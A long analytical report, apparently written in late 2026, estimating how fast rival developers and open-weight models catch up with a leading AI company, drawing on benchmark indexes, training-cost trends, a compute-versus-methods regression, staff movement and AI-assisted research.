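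GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and few organisations could afford to copy it. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to copying such models, followed by engineering skill. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips for about two months, which would cost roughly $3 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times.

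DeepMind had both the chips and the skill. It finished training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in December 2020, but published nothing about it for another year. DeepMind was about seven months behind OpenAI, but anyone judging by publication dates would have thought it was 18 months behind.

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Its developers published the paper without the code, and many scientists objected. Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, including its training code, in November. Google DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 code that same month.

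OpenAI's o1 was the first widely available reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI said in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it hid the model's full working from users. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on the method, 130 days after o1-preview. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

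R1 scores higher than o1-preview but lower than the full o1 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 on this scale and GPT-5 at 150. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, o1-preview has 135.8, R1 has 139.7, and the full o1, which came out in December 2024, has 142.7. The first open-weight model to pass the full o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, seven months after the full o1 came out.

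DeepSeek later said R1's additional training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model's final training run. Those figures exclude staff, experiments and abandoned runs.

The 2026 case was the fastest. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the model equalled Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days before Kimi's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on a different index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, two points more than Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and three fewer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

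Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training the 3-trillion-weight Kimi K3, which it had introduced in July, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

### Does published code make copying faster?

In these cases, the systems with the least published detail did not take the longest to match. OpenAI published far more about GPT-3 than about o1, yet researchers waited 23 months for the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 and four months for the weights of one comparable to o1-preview. By 2024, several companies had large clusters of chips and engineers who had trained big models before, so they needed less published detail.

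Publication makes small-scale copying very fast. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had used its published method to teach a small model to reason through an arithmetic game, for about $30 of computing. Matching R1's overall ability took longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached practically the same score in Epoch AI's data (139.6) 98 days after R1's release. DeepSeek had needed only a month more to pass o1-preview without a published method, and Alibaba already had its own reasoning model when R1 came out.

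Similarly, Meta published a paper in February 2023 that described the design of its LLaMA model and listed the public sources of the training data. Another Berkeley group trained a copy, OpenLLaMA, on a public reconstruction of that data and released it in June, 103 days after the original. The 7-billion-weight versions of the two models score 96.0 and 90.8 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error.

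Openness can also remove the reason to make a copy. Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, in July 2021, but not its training code. A group of academics released OpenFold, a version retrained from scratch, about 11 months later. A rival to AlphaFold 3 appeared in four months, although its developers had much less information to work from. Biologists could already run AlphaFold 2, so most did not need a second version, while the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 gave companies a market for an alternative.

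These comparisons can't isolate the effect of published code, because the teams, budgets and years all differ. But they suggest that withholding code and weights delays a well-funded competitor by weeks or a few months. A team with little compute may never catch up, even with access to both.

All these times also come from attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts seldom appear in print, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about theirs. The few known failures came from people who had announced their plans. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June 2019 that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2, then decided not to release his model, which turned out to be weaker than the original. The volunteer group EleutherAI formed in 2020 to build an open GPT-3, but the largest model it released, in February 2022, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

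The missing failures would matter a lot for predicting whether a particular team will catch up. They matter less for estimating how long the frontier is delayed, unless there are so few competitors that one failed training run could add months.

### How fast does copying get cheaper?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In July 2024 he trained an equivalent model in 24 hours on a single server with eight chips, for $672. By early 2026 the job took about three hours and $73. The cost had fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, because chips, software and training methods had improved.

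The price of using AI has fallen much faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. According to Epoch AI, no other transformative technology in history has fallen in price this fast.

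The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model that is good enough, so it includes savings that don't help a team train one. For instance, a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol equals the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but OpenAI didn't necessarily train Sol for 15% of Astra's budget.

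Falling costs help a late imitator far more than a close competitor. If the cost of training a frontier model fell 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, a $500 million training run would cost about $370 million after four months and $80 million after two years. A runner-up that wants to replace a stopped leader quickly must therefore spend nearly as much as the leader did. Small teams and the people who use their models gain most from waiting. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

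### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most are calculated by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. They differ in which tests they use, how closely the scores must match, and whether they measure the gap on the day of a release or average it over time.

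Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of three months, or about seven points, on its general index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and eight points. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The average therefore includes the weeks when the best open-weight model is getting old and its successor hasn't been released.

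By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days between. The other releases in Raschka's comparison ranged from 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) to 175 days behind (Amazon's Ergo, in December 2026). Ergo is the best American open-weight model, so without the Chinese releases the gap would have been about six months instead of three.

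The choice of tests can change the answer even more. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good example because several groups have placed it:

- *Epoch AI's index*: 3.5 months behind, since o1-preview was the first closed model with a higher score.
- *A composite of four benchmarks*: about seven months behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives DeepSeek-V3 94.1 points and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, 95.5.
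- *The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*: 9.8 months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*

On that last measure, the gap had narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months by the middle of 2026.

Most of these benchmarks are public, so developers can train their models on similar or even identical questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight benchmarks with private questions to nine public ones. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively, and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

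Estimates of the gap are also higher for hacking skills than on the general indexes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

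AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives the network attack result less weight because it has few such tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

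By October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on its own index of hacking skills, roughly where closed models had been in March or April. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Open-weight developers had apparently not matched those jumps half a year later, although they were only about three months behind on general ability.

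If a stop affects every closed developer, three or four months is therefore a low estimate of the gap. Six to ten months is more plausible for hacking, or for any other capability that developers can't practise for on public tests.

### Why is eight points both four months and seven?

Epoch AI's two figures for spring 2026, a gap of eight points and a lag of four months, seem inconsistent. Epoch AI got the four months by matching dates, but the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate eight points should take nearly seven months.

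Most of the difference comes from how generously Epoch AI defines a match. Every score on the index has a margin of error, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

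Much of the remaining difference may come from how fast the record score has risen recently. In Epoch AI's September data, it rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, eight points take 5.3 months. The record also jumps whenever somebody releases a better model, so the date it passed a given score can be weeks earlier or later than a steady rise would suggest.

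When estimating the effect of a stop, it is better to treat an eight-point gap as six or seven months. The gap in the delay formula is the progress the follower still has to make, and that amount is no smaller when a model is statistically hard to tell apart from an older one.

### How close are the closed developers to one another?

When only one leading developer stops, the runner-up is usually another closed developer, and the gap is shorter. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 158.2 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model from any other company, had 156.6. At 14 points a year, the 1.6-point difference is about 1.4 months of progress. The margins of error were several times larger than this difference and overlapped almost completely, so GPT-5.5 might not have been ahead.

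Epoch AI recalculates every score when new test results arrive. By September, the recalculated scores were 158.7 for GPT-5.5 and 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 3.5 months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had become the runner-up for the spring with 155.9, 2.3 months behind GPT-5.5. OpenAI also sold GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing for each answer. It scored 161.7, five months ahead of Opus 4.7 on the same trend.

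That five-month lead lasted 47 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a score of 162.5. Anthropic could presumably release it so soon because it had been training the model for some time. If OpenAI had stopped work on the day it released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic had carried on as it did, a model of equal ability would have arrived about a month and a half later.

The same comparison is possible for earlier records. Epoch AI's September scores include 12 record-setting reasoning models that another developer later equalled or beat:

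| Record-setting model | Date | First match from another developer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
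| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

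The average wait was 98 days and the median was 104, or a little over three months. Some of the longer waits depend on very small differences in score. The AI company xAI released Grok 4 within 84 days of o3, but it scored 0.15 points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 0.09 points lower. If both count as matches, the median drops to 90 days.

The 12 waits are not independent, since Gemini 3 Pro ended four of them. The leader also kept working during this period and the others could learn from it, so the wait after a real stop might be longer. But the waits are more direct evidence than the trend line, because they measure how long competitors took to reach a level the leader had already reached.

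The lead changed hands again in the autumn of 2026. On 23 October, Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At the trend of 14 points a year, five points equal 4.3 months of progress. Comparing dates instead of scores gives almost no gap on that day, because GPT-6 Astra had shared the record until Fable 5.2 came out.

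OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 and a point or two ahead of Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the top two models on Epoch AI's index, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI's gap was therefore smaller than the 4.3 months it had been on the trend line a week earlier.

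Together, these figures suggest a gap of one to four months between the leading closed developer and the runner-up in late 2026. The tests are not precise enough to narrow that range. Using its newest method, Epoch AI estimates only a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If Fable 5.2 is a sign that progress has sped up, a five-point lead also represents less time than it used to.

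Which company leads and which is second can depend on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Stopping OpenAI at that point would have removed the leader in mathematics but not the leader in programming, the skill that contributes most directly to building the next AI model.

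### What unreleased models do to the estimates

All these gaps are between models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jump in hacking skills, has no score in Epoch AI's September data.

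The time between two companies' releases can overstate or understate how far behind the follower was, depending on how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it. The time between the finish dates equals the time between the releases, plus the leader's holding time, minus the follower's. Suppose the releases are two months apart. If the leader tested its model for three months before release and the follower for one, the follower finished four months after the leader. If the leader tested for one month and the follower for three, they finished at the same time.

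The true gap between open-weight and closed developers is probably larger than the published estimates, because open-weight developers compete partly by releasing early and have less reason to keep a finished model private. Between two closed developers, the direction of the error is harder to guess, because either the leader or the follower may be holding back a model. OpenAI's released models understated what it could do while it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. DeepMind was the follower when it held back Gopher for a year, so in that case the follower's progress was hidden.

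## What does a leading developer have that is not public?

A runner-up can't see the leader's training code, data or internal notes, but it often builds a model about as good within a few months. It must therefore have its own version of most of what the leader keeps private: training methods, data, tacit knowledge, large amounts of compute, and models used only inside the company. If the leader stops, the delay depends on which of these assets the runner-up lacks.

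### Is it the compute or the methods?

People in the industry call a company's unpublished methods its "secret sauce". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of these methods from the effect of compute. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of weights times the number of word fragments in its training text. Then they fitted this equation:

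logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%. The 30 months are divided into three periods, and the period effect covers improvements that reached the whole field. The developer effect is positive if a company's models consistently do better than their compute predicts. The remainder is specific to each model.

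Large companies tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two on scores have to be separated. Mertens and colleagues measured how much each factor improved the equation's fit, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Compute's share rose to 45% when only the ten major developers were included. The developer's share was between 14% and 18% overall, and higher when the sample was split by model size.

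At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30%. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90%.

Methods mattered most for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the drop. Nvidia and Microsoft were the most efficient developers by this measure. A typical small developer would have needed about 60 times more compute to match their results. Even within one company, some models were over 40 times more efficient than others, so having the methods doesn't guarantee a good result.

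### How far ahead is the leader at any one time?

The 80–90% figure explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but not why the leader is ahead of the runner-up on a given day, which is what matters when one developer stops. The developer effects are more useful for explaining that lead. The table converts the paper's coefficients into how much compute another developer would have needed to match one unit of OpenAI's.

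| Developer | All 809 models | Only larger models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Google | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 4.6 | 4.2 |

A runner-up whose compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI compute did in 2025, would make up a 1.2-fold disadvantage in about two months, a 1.7-fold disadvantage in six months and a 4.0-fold disadvantage in 15 months. These figures are rough, because OpenAI's effect in the full sample can't be reliably distinguished from zero. They suggest that a rival with enough chips could overcome any advantage OpenAI got from its methods.

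A small team with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute and the methods of a typical small developer is in a very different position. If OpenAI's model scored 85%, the coefficients predict that the team's would score about 19%, or about 35% if OpenAI gave the team all of its methods. Open code therefore helps such a team a good deal, but doesn't let it resume work at the frontier, which another well-funded developer could do even without the code.

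A company with Google's chips and staff could fall well behind in released models and return to the top with a single release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. After more than seven months without a new model in its larger class, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. It scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

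Having more compute remains an advantage when training becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that a more efficient method lets more developers reach an existing capability and also lets the developers with the most compute reach a new one. If everyone learns the method at once, the largest developers stay ahead. If they keep the method secret, they may widen their lead.

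### What the regression can't show

The study's most serious limitation is that it leaves out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. Their data also end in March 2025, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference equivalent to about 19 months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, but some must still be due to compute, since reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lot of it.

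The compute figures are also uncertain. Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so the researchers used an outside website's estimates for 16 models. Half of the frontier comparison depends on GPT-4.5, which was presumably one of them. Compute remained the main factor when the researchers removed all 16. Most of the 809 models are also adaptations of a much smaller set of base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent training projects.

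MMLU-Pro tests mainly knowledge and short problems, not long programming tasks. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance, but developers' own methods mattered somewhat more. A leader could therefore have a larger private advantage in one skill than its general scores suggest, particularly if it has focused on that skill.

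### Does the runner-up have the same methods and data?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was probably the most valuable unpublished method of 2024. Competitors matched the first reasoning models within about four months, but they may have taken longer to learn to use the method as well as OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025.

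If both companies sped up for the same reason, Anthropic took more than a year to get the full benefit of the method. That is an inference from a few noisy scores, and Anthropic may have had other priorities. But it suggests that a runner-up might match the leader's latest model in a few months and still take much longer to improve at the leader's speed, which release dates don't show. If the leader stopped during that time, the runner-up could close the gap quickly but then improve more slowly than the leader would have.

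Training data is harder to compare because developers disclose little about it. Much of the raw text comes from the same public web pages. Developers also buy human feedback and expert-written tasks, sometimes from the same suppliers. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google planned to leave Scale AI, one of the largest of these suppliers, after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it. Scale's customers feared that the deal would expose their research plans to Meta. A runner-up can order similar data if it knows what to ask for, but it can't buy the records of how people use the leader's products. To collect similar records, it needs its own customers, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have.

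Tacit knowledge may also be becoming less scarce. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), attendance had fallen that year and one team had stopped holding the sessions, because AI agents were good at solving such problems. If a competitor's agents are equally good, it can solve many of the same problems without hiring somebody who has seen them before. Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did.

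Developers other than the leader also have unreleased models. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users.

### How much do developers still publish?

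Developers used to publish many of their methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model in detail. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months is longer than the usual gap between the leader and the runner-up, so a runner-up that waited for the paper would learn the method too late for it to help much.

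The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by academic researchers, scores companies on what they disclose about their models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. They had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

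Open-weight developers still publish a lot about their methods. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model explained the design, the training schedule and the chip-hours used, and in February 2025 the company released several of the programs it uses to run training efficiently. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a new algorithm for keeping large training runs stable. Neither company released its training data. A new team can therefore learn a lot from these developers about how to build a strong model, but much less about what the leader did to get ahead of them.

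Mertens and colleagues' results are weakly consistent with this decline in publication. They estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective between the first and last periods. Nearly all of that gain came by the end of the middle period, in June 2024. Perhaps less progress was reaching the whole field by then. But the new ideas of late 2024 went largely into reasoning models, which the study excludes.

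Companies have recently become more open about how fast they are progressing, but not about how they achieve it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own loss curve (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A competitor can use such curves to judge how far behind it is and whether a large improvement is possible, but it still has to work out how to achieve that improvement.

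### How quickly do methods spread when people change jobs?

When staff move to another company, they take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them. For example, former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders knew how to train a large language model, but they still needed about two years to raise money, hire a team, obtain chips and build a product.

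Employees often move to established competitors, where they can use what they know much sooner. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Some of the people who left these companies would have known about methods their next employer lacked.

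Nobody seems to have measured how long a particular AI method takes to spread in this way. The best general evidence is from 1985, when Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* reported a survey of 100 American companies. Rivals usually learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they usually learned in some detail, within about a year, how the finished version worked. They learned through departing employees, but also through suppliers, customers, conversations between engineers and examining the product. AI methods may spread faster, because many AI companies are in the same city and their staff know one another.

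The law also affects how quickly knowledge spreads when staff change jobs. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco company on Friday and start at another on Monday. They may not take confidential files or disclose trade secrets, but they will still remember which experiments failed. In Britain such agreements can be valid, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff from competitors for up to a year. After a year, much of what those people knew about the frontier would be out of date.

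A year is much longer than a gap of one to four months, so job changes can't be the main reason runners-up stay so close, unless methods spread much faster in AI than in Mansfield's industries. Independent discovery is probably at least as important. Companies with similar models and chips run into similar problems and often try the same solutions.

### What if the leader's AI speeds up its research?

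A leading developer's best model could differ from its other private assets. If the developer uses that model for research, it may build the next one faster, use that one to work faster still, and pull away from competitors. Several companies published evidence about this in 2026.

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

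Claude also became much better at narrow research tasks. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Its judgement was less advanced. In 64% of 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's. But when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

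OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), found that agents working without help in October completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

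None of these figures measures how much faster the next model arrives. Suppose half the time on a project goes into work that AI makes four times faster, and the other half into waiting for experiments and deciding what to do, which AI doesn't speed up. The whole project is then only 1.6 times faster. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

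Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

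### Is OpenAI's research already accelerating?

The strongest sign of acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. On OpenAI's scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

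The drop has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve AI doing the research. The pseudonymous LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated human ideas and a large supply of new chips all at once. The data are consistent with this, since GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. If gw is right, much of the drop was a one-off recovery, and its speed is weak evidence of what OpenAI could do next.

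General capability indexes also show no matching jump. In a research note on 5 December 2026, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so an improvement in prediction may not produce an equal improvement in test scores. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, describes the note. It is still unclear whether AI has made OpenAI's research much faster, and a backlog of ordinary improvements seems at least as good an explanation for the lower loss.

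### Would competitors have the same advantage?

Stopping the leader would cause a longer delay if it had an advantage that its competitors lacked. Suppose the leader has 28% of the world's research effort and its competitors are one month behind. With λ at 0.5 and nobody moving to another company, stopping the leader delays a capability that is two years away by 5.5 months. If the leader's private AI makes its research 1.6 times as productive and competitors get no such help, its share of effective research rises to 38%, and the delay to 7.8 months. If the competitors' own AI gives them the same boost, the leader's share returns to 28% and the delay to 5.5 months.

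The second case looks closer to the situation in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier and use them to write most or much of their code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with the actual lengths inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These factors are similar, so they give no sign that OpenAI's agents had a large advantage over Google's in everyday research.

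Even with a good model, smaller developers may not be able to run it enough to keep up. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to its November report. At that rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million of AI annually. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the chips it uses for this could otherwise train models or serve customers. A university group with downloaded weights could run the same kind of agents, but only a few at a time.

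## Would the others keep their pace without a leader to follow?

A company can have chips, staff and a good model and still not know what to try next. So far, the runners-up have had a leader to watch, and they might slow down if it stopped.

### The argument that followers need a leader

One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that many researchers had been experimenting with reasoning models, but that the idea needed OpenAI's o1 to attract vast resources. The commenter saw no strong evidence that anyone outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) nearly as effectively. The commenter thought it might arrive 5–10 years later if those three stopped.

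Another commenter doubted that anyone else would have kept scaling up language models for many years if OpenAI hadn't. Many academics were sceptical of scaling, and an unfashionable idea can go unused for a long time, as neural networks once did. Very large projects also attract talented people to the field, give engineers experience running huge clusters and give chipmakers a reason to adapt their products.

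Some researchers at companies behind the leader partly agree. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said Chinese developers excel at "optimising within existing frameworks" but lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm", according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Yao still thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in that time below 20%, as Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

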